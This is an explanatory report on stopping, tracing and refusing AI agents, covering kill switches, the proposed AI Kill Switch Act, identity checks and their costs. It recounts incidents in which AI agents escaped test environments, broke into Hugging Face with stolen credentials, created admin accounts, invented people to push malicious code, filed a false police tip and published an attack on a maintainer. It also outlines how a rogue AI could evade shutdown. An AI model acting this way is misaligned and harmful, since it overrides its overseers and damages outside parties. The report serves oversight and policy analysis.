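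The system that translates website names into numerical addresses is more centralised. Twelve organisations operate its 13 root servers, and nine of those organisations have their headquarters in the United States. Even if all the root servers went offline, stored copies of their data would keep many lookups working for about a day. An AI could also skip the names and use numerical addresses directly.

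Cutting physical connections would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites. The world has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but private and satellite links would remain.

Any of these shutdowns might contain the AI but would not remove it. People would then have to organise its removal without the internet, while hospitals, banks and power companies struggled with the same outage.

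An electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the ground could damage electronics almost instantly. Vermeer estimates that the pulse from one explosion would be strong over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150 explosions, with gaps between them for the atmosphere to recover.

The damage on the ground would be hard to predict. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the electromagnetic pulse tenfold, so computers in a data centre might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

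The specialised AI tools would spread from machine to machine, as the rogue AI had done. One type, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. Another would hunt for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other options, but they are still speculative. A hunting program that people could fully control might be too restricted to defeat the rogue AI, while a less restricted one might itself escape control.

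Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable and recommends planning with other countries before a crisis. If authorities know which machines are involved, cutting power to a data centre would probably work better and do less damage.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Most of the practical switches belong to private companies, which decide whether to build and use them. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) would require the largest AI companies to have a switch and would let the government order them to use it. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face incident.

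The Act would cover a company that meets three conditions:

- It operates an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, or a product that includes such a system.
- It makes this technology available to third parties, for example through a hosted service.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year. Under the current definitions, the workshop's hosting company would fall far below the revenue threshold, so the duties would apply mainly to large model providers.

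The bill also exempts anyone who operates or offers the technology only for personal, academic or other non-commercial use. A university or a hobbyist could therefore download a very powerful model and run it without a kill switch. The exemption spares researchers the cost of compliance, but non-commercial use doesn't make a model easier to control.

A covered company would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the technology down. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to an earlier version. Of the four required measures, suspending an account best suits a case like the workshop's because it doesn't affect other customers. None of the four would stop copies of an open-weight model that people had already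 downloaded.

The government could order a company to act after a "covered incident". The bill lists four kinds:

- An AI system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A system's unintended behaviour kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- A system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

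All four exclude anything that happens during red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses, or other structured testing.

The definition of loss of control is very broad. A coding agent that cheats to pass its tests is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, even if it does no damage. The main limit on the government's order is that it must be proportionate to the incident.

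The bill's shutdown power is also narrower than its sponsors suggest, because it allows an emergency order only after an incident has occurred. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power to shut down systems that can cause catastrophic harm. It cites two Anthropic models that the Department of Commerce shut down under an export law because of their hacking abilities. If those models were capable of serious harm but had not yet caused an incident, the government would still have needed the export law to shut them down.

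The Secretary of Homeland Security would issue the order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model's parameters and activity records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance, inspecting the site if necessary. The bill does not specify how many hours a company has to shut a system down.

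A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to reply. No reply would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force in the meantime, so a mistaken shutdown could easily last several days. The company could also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

Violating an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. A company that barely meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from the technology, so the higher penalty would be about 15 times its daily revenue. For a company that earns $50 billion a year, the same penalty would be about 15% of daily revenue, and the company might pay it while fighting the order in court.

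Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, expects a reliable kill switch to help developers release products faster and win customers in riskier markets. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) cautions that the government would still rely on profit-driven companies to cooperate.

### Whether the Act would have covered the Hugging Face incident

Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face incident, but the text might not have covered it. The models broke in during an internal evaluation, so OpenAI could have argued that the exclusion for structured testing applied. The government could have replied that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which Hugging Face's live servers were not. But the bill does not define "other structured testing". Limiting the exclusion to behaviour that stays inside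 the test environment would remove the doubt.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers unreleased models, because one of its three conditions is that the technology be offered to third parties. The model that drove most of the break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so it had no customers and earned no revenue. If the conditions apply to each model separately, the Act would not have covered the prototype. If a company qualifies through any of its products, the duties would probably extend to all its models above the $100 million threshold, including unreleased ones. The second reading makes more sense if the aim is to prevent such incidents, since a company may run its most capable models internally before releasing them.

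Even if the Act had applied, an emergency order would probably have come too late. The government would have had to learn of the incident first, and until 19 July even OpenAI had not detected the activity that led it to discover the break-in. OpenAI could already stop the tests itself by then, and it began doing so the same day.

The Act's reporting duty might have helped more. A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident after learning of it. Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI noticed forbidden internet access and an agent exchanging messages with other agents through an unauthorised channel. Much of the early activity of this kind took place in training runs, which are arguably not tests. If what the team noticed had counted as a covered incident, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 10 June, a month before the break-in. Officials would still have had to recognise its importance,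 which the leaders of OpenAI's own incident response did not do in early July.

The U.S. Congress record lists the bill as introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

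## Agents whose host is anonymous or unmonitored

A hosting company can stop an agent in seconds, but only if someone can find the company and someone there is watching. Suppose the carrier's vans sell out again, this time because a reseller who doesn't want to be found uses an agent to book every delivery slot and resell them at a profit. The carrier's options depend on where he runs the agent.

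### Four kinds of host

The reseller could run an open-weight model on a computer at home, with no hosting company or model provider involved. The AI Kill Switch Act would not reach a model he has already downloaded, and VET would not help because it cannot compel a host to prove anything. The carrier sees only a network address. The reseller's internet provider knows which subscriber was using that address, but will usually name him only to the police or a court, and he can hide the address by routing his traffic through other people's machines. His main constraint is hardware, since the most capable open-weight models need several expensive chips.

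The reseller could instead rent a server under a false name or a stolen identity. A trace would then lead to nobody or to a straw principal. But the hosting company still controls the machine and can shut the agent down without knowing who rented the server. The carrier only has to work out which company owns the network address. After a shutdown, the reseller can rent another server elsewhere.

No single company runs decentralised hosting. People rent out spare computers on a shared market, where software matches them with customers and handles payment in cryptocurrency. An agent that holds the key to a crypto wallet could pay for its own hosting. Each owner can stop whatever is running on their computer but probably doesn't know what it is, and a copy of the agent can start again on someone else's computer.

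Depriving such an agent of resources would be easier than switching it off. If its wallet holds €3,000 and it spends €20 a day, it will last 150 days unless it earns more. It also needs a model, and a commercial provider could cut off its account. Running an open-weight model instead would mean renting more powerful machines and spending the money faster.

The fourth kind of host is a reputable organisation that runs an agent on its own machines without monitoring it. All three controls are available, but nobody uses them until someone notices a problem.

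| Host | Identity binding | Revocation | Kill switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private machine with an open-weight model | Only where a service demands it | Works for credentials that services check | The owner, or police who find the machine |
| Rented server under a false identity | Leads to the wrong person or to nobody | Works for credentials that services check | The hosting company, after a complaint |
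| Decentralised hosting with a crypto wallet | Only where a service demands it | Works for credentials that services check, but not for the wallet's key | Each computer's owner, one computer at a time |
| Known host that is not watching | Works if the host signs its agents' requests | Works once someone notices | Works once someone notices |

The best-documented cases from 2026 involve hosts of the fourth kind. OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute each discovered that their own agents had acted on strangers' systems. Anonymous hosts may cause at least as much trouble, but their cases are harder to document because a reseller who is hiding doesn't keep logs or publish reports as large organisations do.

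### How Hugging Face's intruder was identified

The models that left OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face partly by using its users' credentials, which were already exposed on the internet. Anyone who checked those credentials would have found real account holders who had nothing to do with the intrusion.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before anyone knew its source. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the intrusion to an autonomous agent system but leaves open whether that system used a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model. This matters for stopping an attack because an open-weight model may have no provider that can cut off the attacker.

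The company could protect itself without knowing the answer. It revoked and replaced the affected credentials, rebuilt the compromised machines and reported the intrusion to the police.

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company knew that the intrusion came from OpenAI's own agents. According to OpenAI, an alert on 19 July led its staff to investigate unexpected activity by its models. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the intrusion. Its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the account the agents had used at the outside service.

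The two companies therefore made the link a week after the intrusion ended, by comparing what each had found. Hugging Face's record of cancelled credentials was useful as evidence as well as for defence. Publishing fingerprints of those credentials on 16 July might have helped another host recognise them, but OpenAI would first have had to find the credentials in its own files.

Revocation was less effective inside OpenAI. On 5 July, after agents caused an outage, staff revoked the agents' credentials and took the affected system offline. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the public internet the next day. By 19 July, agents in one test could create new administrator credentials for an internal system.

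Cancelling such credentials one by one is inadequate because an agent can create new ones faster than a person can cancel them. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, but they also had to rebuild systems and cut off the research environment's outgoing network access.

The general remedy is to cancel whatever makes the credentials valid. If an agent has obtained an issuer's signing key, the issuer must replace the key and every service must stop accepting the old one. This also cancels the credentials of every honest agent. An issuer equipped to renew 10 million tokens every five minutes could replace them all in about five minutes, whereas one equipped to renew them only once every 24 hours would need about a day. Short-lived tokens therefore also let their issuer recover quickly from a stolen key.

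Finding every copy of the models took longer than revoking credentials. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving that family of research models, then found one more version and shut it down on 29 July. They had full access to their own machines, while an outsider looking for copies on other people's machines would have much less information.

Hugging Face's investigators also had trouble proving who they were. They first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards could not distinguish them from the attacker and blocked them. They instead analysed more than 17,000 recorded events with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they ran on Hugging Face's machines. A credential for verified security teams might have let the providers make an exception, but attackers would then have had a strong reason to steal one.

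### Known hosts that were not watching

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, so the figures are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

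In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code, but a maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused. This was a small Sybil attack by an agent whose host, a government institute, was not trying to hide. Personhood credentials would have made the attack harder, since the agent could not have obtained one for each invented person.

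One agent also left behind accounts and instructions, which later agents found and used. Ending the first agent's run did not close its accounts, so a host that stops an agent also needs a list of every account the agent opened. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there.

The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, but nobody had set up live monitoring of the exercise. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff terminated every run within an hour. The kill switch worked well, but up to three days had passed before anyone knew to use it.

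Anthropic took much longer to notice a smaller incident. In July it had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms.

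On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. It claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of a suspect. The timeline after that was slow:

- Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026).
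- The police learned of it on 7 October, when Anthropic told them. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.
- Anthropic published its account on 9 October. The police called the delay unacceptable.

A kill switch could hardly have helped, because submitting a form takes a moment. The form accepted tips without a name, and the model left the name blank, so identity binding might have helped. If Anthropic had signed the request with its domain, the police website could have rejected the tip as automated, or the police could have asked Anthropic about it in July. Signing works best with hosts like Anthropic, which make mistakes but have no reason to conceal them.

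Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the false tip with three other kinds of behaviour, including running commands on a server through a basic software flaw and getting around restrictions on data that required a fee or a token. Some cases involved federal, state and local government websites. Anthropic judged the impact of the known cases to be minimal, but that assessment covers only what the company found in its logs, and the false tip shows that a case can remain there for a long time before anyone finds it.

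Another incident went unnoticed for about seven months. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside system during a test that was supposed to have no internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three similar incidents but missed this one because the search left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across those transcripts in August while preparing material for METR.

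Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million, or about 2%, for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The search shows that a host can check its past activity at this scale, but nobody had looked in the right place for the evidence from January, which had been available all along.

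Both organisations have since restricted what their agents can reach, so that they rely less on noticing a problem in time. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. AISI now requires a justification for giving agents internet access and is building monitoring that can block an action as it happens. The workshop's hosting company has to leave internet access on because its customers' agents need it to order plywood, but it could limit how many forms an agent submits per hour and have a person read complaints from outsiders like the carrier.

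### An agent with an anonymous operator

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. In February 2026, he rejected a code contribution from an agent called MJ Rathbun, partly because the project requires human involvement in new contributions. The agent published a 1,100-word post attacking him. Shambaugh wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

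Nobody knew who ran the agent. Its public activity record showed that it worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the post 8 hours in. Shambaugh considers this good evidence that the agent was acting on its own at the time, though someone may have told it beforehand to retaliate.

The operator came forward in mid-February but remained anonymous. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he described the project as a social experiment and said he had neither ordered the post nor read it before publication. He ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. He switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did. He left the agent running for six days after the post appeared.

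The operator could have stopped the agent at any time, and GitHub could have closed its account. Each model provider could have cut off the operator's access, but each saw only part of the agent's work and might not have recognised it as a problem. Shambaugh could only publish a reply and ask the operator to shut the agent down. The agent's GitHub account is no longer active.

Shambaugh had asked anyone claiming to own the agent to prove it by posting a unique key from one of the agent's accounts. This would have shown him that he was talking to the operator without revealing the operator's identity, so he still would not have known whom to sue.

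Shambaugh writes that agents like this one can be used for harassment with "zero traceability". That is true for a private person working alone, but a court order might have revealed more about the operator. In the United States, a victim of defamation can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order companies to disclose identifying information. GitHub would probably have had an email address and network addresses, and the model providers might have had payment details. Many courts first require evidence that the claim is sound, because the same procedure could expose an honest critic. The process can take months, and it fails if every detail the operator gave was false.

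Shambaugh wants rules on identifying agents, tracing their owners and holding operators liable, and he wants platforms to be required to enforce them. GitHub's terms already make a person responsible for each automated account, but opening one takes little more than an email address. A stricter check at sign-up could have given Shambaugh's lawyer the operator's name, but it would not have helped if the operator had published the post on his own site.

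### Why attribution changes the response

If an agent attacks from an unknown host, a government, a criminal or a careless company could be responsible, or the agent may no longer be under anyone's control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise about this problem. Participants played senior US national security officials advising the president after rogue AI agents launched a global cyberattack.

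They recommended very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they thought the attack came from China, terrorists, a rogue AI agent or some other source. They therefore wanted a way to attribute such an attack quickly.

The responses conflict because retaliating against China might deter a Chinese attack but would not stop a rogue agent, and China could then refuse to help the United States remove the agent's copies from Chinese machines. Waiting for certainty about the attacker would give any rogue agents more time to spread.

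Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if a rogue agent was responsible, because the agents in the scenario were spread across so many systems. They prioritized faster analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed plan made before a crisis. The four rounds of role-play show that officials may make matters worse if they respond without knowing who or what is responsible, but not which response would have worked.

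The Hugging Face intrusion was a much milder version of the same problem. Until OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, the public evidence was consistent with a criminal using either a hosted or an open-weight model. The right response turned out to be for OpenAI to end its own tests. Hugging Face could replace credentials, repair its systems and block further access without knowing who was running the agents, but stopping them at their source required that knowledge.

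### Refusing agents that cannot identify themselves

Services can refuse to deal with an agent even if nobody can find its host. This is the main remedy for anonymous agents because it needs no cooperation from the host. The reseller could keep his agent running indefinitely, but it would earn him nothing if every carrier demanded proof of an accountable owner.

Not every carrier will. Let *q* be the share of the value he seeks that lies behind identity checks. The remaining share, 1 − *q*, stays open to him. Stolen or borrowed identities also reopen part of the guarded share. If they recover a fraction *s* of it, the total he can still reach is

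1 − *q* + *q* × *s*.

| Share behind checks (*q*) | No stolen identities | Stolen identities recover 10% | Stolen identities recover 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 55% | 65% |
| 80% | 20% | 28% | 44% |
| 95% | 5% | 14.5% | 33.5% |
| 100% | 0% | 10% | 30% |

Suppose an anonymous operator could make €10,000 a month if no service checked identities, and running the agent costs him €1,000. He will carry on as long as he can still make more than 10% of that income. If he has no stolen identities, checks must block more than 90% of it before he gives up. If stolen identities let him recover 30% of the income that checks would otherwise block, he makes a profit even when every service checks. Beyond a certain point, it is therefore better to make existing checks harder to fool than to persuade more services to adopt them.

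Making identities more expensive reduces abuse only on carriers that check them. With *q* at 80% and *s* at 30%, stolen identities bring him €2,400 a month. If they cost more than that, he will stop buying them, but he will still make €2,000 a month from the carriers that don't check, which is twice his costs.

These calculations also assume that each carrier's value to him doesn't depend on what the other carriers do. In practice, resellers shut out elsewhere would turn to the carriers without checks, and those carriers would have more trouble than before. That gives them a good reason to adopt checks too, but until they do, the checks that protect everyone else leave their customers worse off.

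The value of *q* varies greatly with what an agent is trying to do. It is high for moving money through banks, which must identify their customers, and close to zero for publishing an insult, because anyone can put up a web page. Matplotlib's rule worked as intended when Shambaugh refused the agent's code, but the agent then attacked him on a site that had no such rule. The police tip form is a harder case, because requiring a name would keep out false tips from agents but also true ones from witnesses who will come forward only if they can stay anonymous.

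A service also has to know that it is dealing with an agent. Some agents already pose as ordinary browsers, and a rule that applies only to declared agents encourages more to do so. To close this gap, the carrier would have to ask every visitor for proof, including the florist when she books a van by hand. It could limit the burden by asking only before an action that could do real damage, such as a tenth booking.

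Refusal would have had mixed results in the 2026 incidents. At Hugging Face, the agents presented real users' valid credentials, so a check for valid credentials alone would have let them in. In AISI's exercise, a limit of one account per person would have hindered the invented reviewers. In Philadelphia, a rule against unsigned automated tips would have worked only if the website could detect that a model had written the tip.

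### Checks on customers, payments and domains

Governments can also target what an anonymous agent needs to keep running, such as servers, money and a domain name. The law is more developed for money and domain names than for servers.

Cloud hosts in the United States have no general duty to verify their customers' identities. A 2021 executive order directed the Department of Commerce to require such checks for foreign customers. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not made it final by the end of 2025. The rule would require hosts to verify a customer's identity and collect details such as name, address, means of payment and network addresses. Even if the rule becomes final, a reseller with a stolen American identity might pass as a domestic customer, whom the proposal does not cover.

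China's Cybersecurity Law has since 2017 required companies that provide internet access or register domains to obtain customers' real identities. The European Union does not generally require cloud hosts to check who their customers are. Since 18 August 2026, however, its e-evidence regulation has allowed authorities in one member state to order a host in another to hand over customer data in a criminal case, normally within 10 days, or within 8 hours in an emergency. The host can hand over only the data it holds, which may include a false name.

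Customer checks can still be useful when they fail to reveal who someone is, because they delay the customer's return after a shutdown. Suppose a host shuts down the reseller's server an hour after he starts using it. If he can open a new account in five minutes, his agent runs for 60 minutes out of every 65, or 92% of the time. If a check takes 24 hours, the agent runs for one hour in 25, or 4% of the time. He can avoid the wait by opening many accounts in advance, but then he needs an identity for each one. The delay only helps if the carrier complains promptly and the host acts promptly, which a customer check doesn't guarantee.

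Banks and card companies have well-established ways to block payments. Cryptocurrency payments are harder to block, although the US Treasury has published sanctioned wallet addresses since 2018, and Americans may not transact with them. Sanctions are meant for threats such as serious cyberattacks, so the Treasury would not use them against someone reselling delivery slots.

Sanctions have limited reach over software that nobody controls. In 2022, the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that mixes cryptocurrency payments to obscure their origin. A federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury had no power to block the parts of the software that nobody could alter, because they were not anyone's property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. An agent's wallet may be easier to treat as property, since whoever holds the key can spend the money, but the owner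 may be impossible to identify.

The type of currency an agent holds matters more in practice. Issuers of the main stablecoins, which are tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar, can freeze them at a particular address. The GENIUS Act, which became US law in July 2025 and takes effect by 18 January 2027 at the latest, requires the issuers it covers to be able to carry out lawful orders to freeze tokens. Bitcoin has no issuer to receive such an order. From July 2027, EU rules will forbid crypto companies to keep anonymous accounts, but people will still be able to hold their own wallets without using a company, and an agent could do the same.

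Domain seizures rely on older forfeiture law. Because the company that runs the .com registry is based in Virginia, a US court can order it to take a domain away from its owner. In July 2024, the Justice Department seized two domains from the Russian operators of a bot farm that ran on AI software. The operators had used the domains to create email addresses for fake social media accounts. After the seizure, they could no longer register accounts with those addresses.

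A seizure would also disable an identity under Web Bot Auth, because services could no longer fetch the agent's public key once their stored copies expired. But the reseller's agent does not need its own domain, since it only visits other people's sites. Forfeiture also requires a link to certain crimes, so it could not normally be used against a defamatory post like the one about Shambaugh. The files for that agent's website were on GitHub, and a complaint to GitHub would have been quicker than a court order and would not have affected anyone else's pages.

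## What the controls cost legitimate users

A check that keeps out the reseller's agent also applies to the workshop's agent. The workshop's owner has to prove who she is, and even then a website may turn her agent away or someone may switch it off by mistake. Agents are so new that there is little direct evidence of how much these controls burden lawful users, but researchers have studied similar checks that governments imposed on people who post online or buy a SIM card.

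### Privacy and speech

From July 2007, South Korea required websites with more than 300,000 visitors a day to verify users' identities before letting them post. Lee (2012), in *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*, says the law was meant to curb libel and false rumours after several celebrity suicides that people linked to malicious comments. Lowering the threshold to 100,000 visitors in 2009 raised the number of covered sites from 37 to 153.

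The law worked much like tracing an agent. Caragliano's *Real Names and Responsible Speech* explains that users could still post under a pseudonym, but the site had to hand over their details if someone sued them for libel or invasion of privacy.

Cho and Kim, in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, measured the law's effect on two political forums, one that displayed nicknames and one that already displayed real names before the law. They counted posts containing any of 34 swear words in the 60 days before and after the law took effect. For comparison, they did the same around a similar date in 2006.

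| Forum and year | Posts with swear words, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nicknames, 2007 | 5.16% | 3.71% |
| Nicknames, 2006 (no law) | 5.95% | 6.68% |
| Real names, 2007 | 4.66% | 4.71% |

Swearing fell by more than a quarter on the nickname forum but hardly changed on the forum that already displayed real names. Most large Korean sites already verified identities at sign-up before 2007, so the law probably worked by reminding people that they could be traced.

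Other measurements were less favourable. Poynter (2012) reported that a study by the Korean communications regulator found that malicious comments fell by only 0.9%. Caragliano cites one study in which the share of posts that censors deleted stayed at about 5%, and others that found fewer violent comments at first but no long-term change.

The evidence on chilled speech is also mixed. In the first three weeks, daily posts on the nickname forum fell from 462 to 388, but the number of people posting hardly changed. Over six months, posting rose well above its earlier level, and Cho and Kim conclude that the law did not reduce participation overall. But post counts do not capture which opinions people withheld. Prosecutors sought up to five years in prison for Park Dae-sung, who criticised the government's economic policy under the name Minerva. A court acquitted him in April 2009, but a case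 like his could silence other critics without noticeably reducing the total number of posts.

The stored identities also attracted thieves. In 2011, hackers stole the personal details of 35 million users of the social network Cyworld, in a country of 49 million people. Large sites already collected such details before the law, so it may not have caused this breach, but it gave them a legal reason to keep collecting them.

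South Korea's Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the country's online identity verification law in August 2012. According to CYRILLA's case summary, *Identity Verification System on Internet*, the judges accepted the aim of preventing illegal posts but found that less restrictive methods could achieve it. They were also not persuaded that the law had reduced abuse. The court later upheld identity verification for message boards run by public institutions, as Choi reports in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*.

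An identity rule for agents could reveal more about users than the Korean law did, because agents read, search and buy as well as post. Anonymous credentials are the best answer to the risk of a data breach, but they protect government critics less if the state can still trace users. Services can limit that harm by never requiring identification to read a page.

### People without identity documents

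The World Bank estimated in 2022 that about 850 million people, roughly half of them children, had no official proof of identity. It estimated that 3.3 billion had no government-recognised digital identity for online transactions. The larger figure matters more here, because someone registering an agent would normally have to prove their identity online. A shopkeeper with a paper birth certificate might be unable to do so.

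Compulsory SIM registration shows how identity requirements can cut legitimate users off from an everyday service. More than 150 countries require buyers of prepaid SIM cards to identify themselves. In April 2022, Nigeria ordered phone companies to block outgoing calls from lines not linked to a national identity number. The order affected more than 70 million lines, regardless of what they were used for. Many of the owners had an identity number or could get one, so the figure does not measure how many people lacked documents. But they could not make calls on those lines until they had linked them.

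The benefits of SIM registration are harder to find. Mexico introduced it in 2009 and repealed it three years later, after an assessment found that it had not helped prevent, investigate or prosecute the crimes it targeted. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, has found no empirical evidence that registration reduces crime. Its members pay for the checks, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the Mexican government had no such reason to abandon its policy.

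Excluding people without documents can also weaken the tracing that registration is supposed to provide. They can ask a relative to register a SIM card for them, and could do the same with an agent. The relative then becomes a straw principal, although nobody intended fraud.

The carrier could exempt small users by letting anyone make nine bookings without identification. A person without documents could then still send parcels, but the exemption would also make Sybil attacks easier. To prevent them, the carrier could ask unidentified customers for a refundable deposit or a hardware token, neither of which requires a passport. Even the €50 assumed earlier for a token may be too much for someone on a low income. Accepting other evidence, such as a letter from an employer or a local organisation, would help people who lack identity documents and can't afford a deposit or token.

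### Who decides which agents may enter

Many websites rely on other companies to check agents. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, handles traffic for about a fifth of all sites and keeps a list of bots it has verified. In August 2025, it removed the AI search company Perplexity from the list. Cloudflare said that when sites blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, Perplexity fetched their pages with software posing as an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for its own, and that a program fetching a page to answer a user's question should not count as a crawler.

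Whoever was right, Cloudflare both made the accusation and decided the penalty, which could affect Perplexity's access to a large part of the web. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in such decisions, because in July 2025 it launched a service that lets sites charge AI crawlers for access. Small developers may be unable to get their bots verified at all. Cloudflare's policy has asked for a bot to make more than 1,000 requests a day across several sites, which an agent that buys plywood once a week would never do.

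Websites choose to use Cloudflare and can override its settings. A Cloudflare engineer co-wrote the Web Bot Auth draft, but any site can check its signatures without going through Cloudflare. This protects agents only if sites do their own checks. Many small sites will rely on the default list, so the company running it should at least publish its reasons for removing a bot and let an independent party hear appeals.

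Amazon's dispute with Perplexity raises a different question, which is whether a site may shut out an agent that its own customer has chosen. Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with an optional AI assistant. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes how the assistant shops:

1. The user asks it to find an item on Amazon.
2. The browser, which runs on the user's computer, requests the page from Amazon and displays it.
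3. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers.
4. Those servers send back instructions for using the page, and the assistant carries them out in the browser.

In March 2026, a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending trial, against this use of Comet. According to *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026), the injunction never took effect because courts put it on hold. The Ninth Circuit appeals court threw it out on 4 August.

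Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. The federal law applies to anyone who intentionally "accesses" a computer without permission. The appeals court held that the user, rather than Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers, because the assistant is a tool and Perplexity only receives screenshots and returns instructions. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) adds that the judges worried Amazon's reading could turn ordinary people who use agents into criminals. The court refused to reconsider on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

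The ruling is narrow and does not give users a right to bring an agent. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) points out that contract and tort claims remain open and that courts could treat more autonomous agents differently. The workshop's agent might be such an agent. It runs on the hosting company's server, which contacts the wholesaler directly, so a court could find that the hosting company is the one gaining access.

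Amazon has since turned to contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on 21 September and had started blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the evening before. Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' passwords. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them.

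Amazon's first objection is reasonable, but an agent that identifies itself is also easier to exclude. Modern Retail (2025) reported that Amazon had added a rule against OpenAI's ChatGPT-User. Amazon also has a competing shopping assistant, which Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026) describes as built into its search bar. A rule requiring agents to identify themselves could therefore help a large shop keep out its rivals' agents, including honest ones.

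Amazon compares Muse to a food delivery app, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is partly fair, because an agent can burden a site that never agreed to deal with it. But Amazon also complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages, which has little to do with security. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, accepts that sites need the power to fend off attacks but expects them to claim more power than they need. He also worries that people could become legally liable for visiting a site without first studying its terms.

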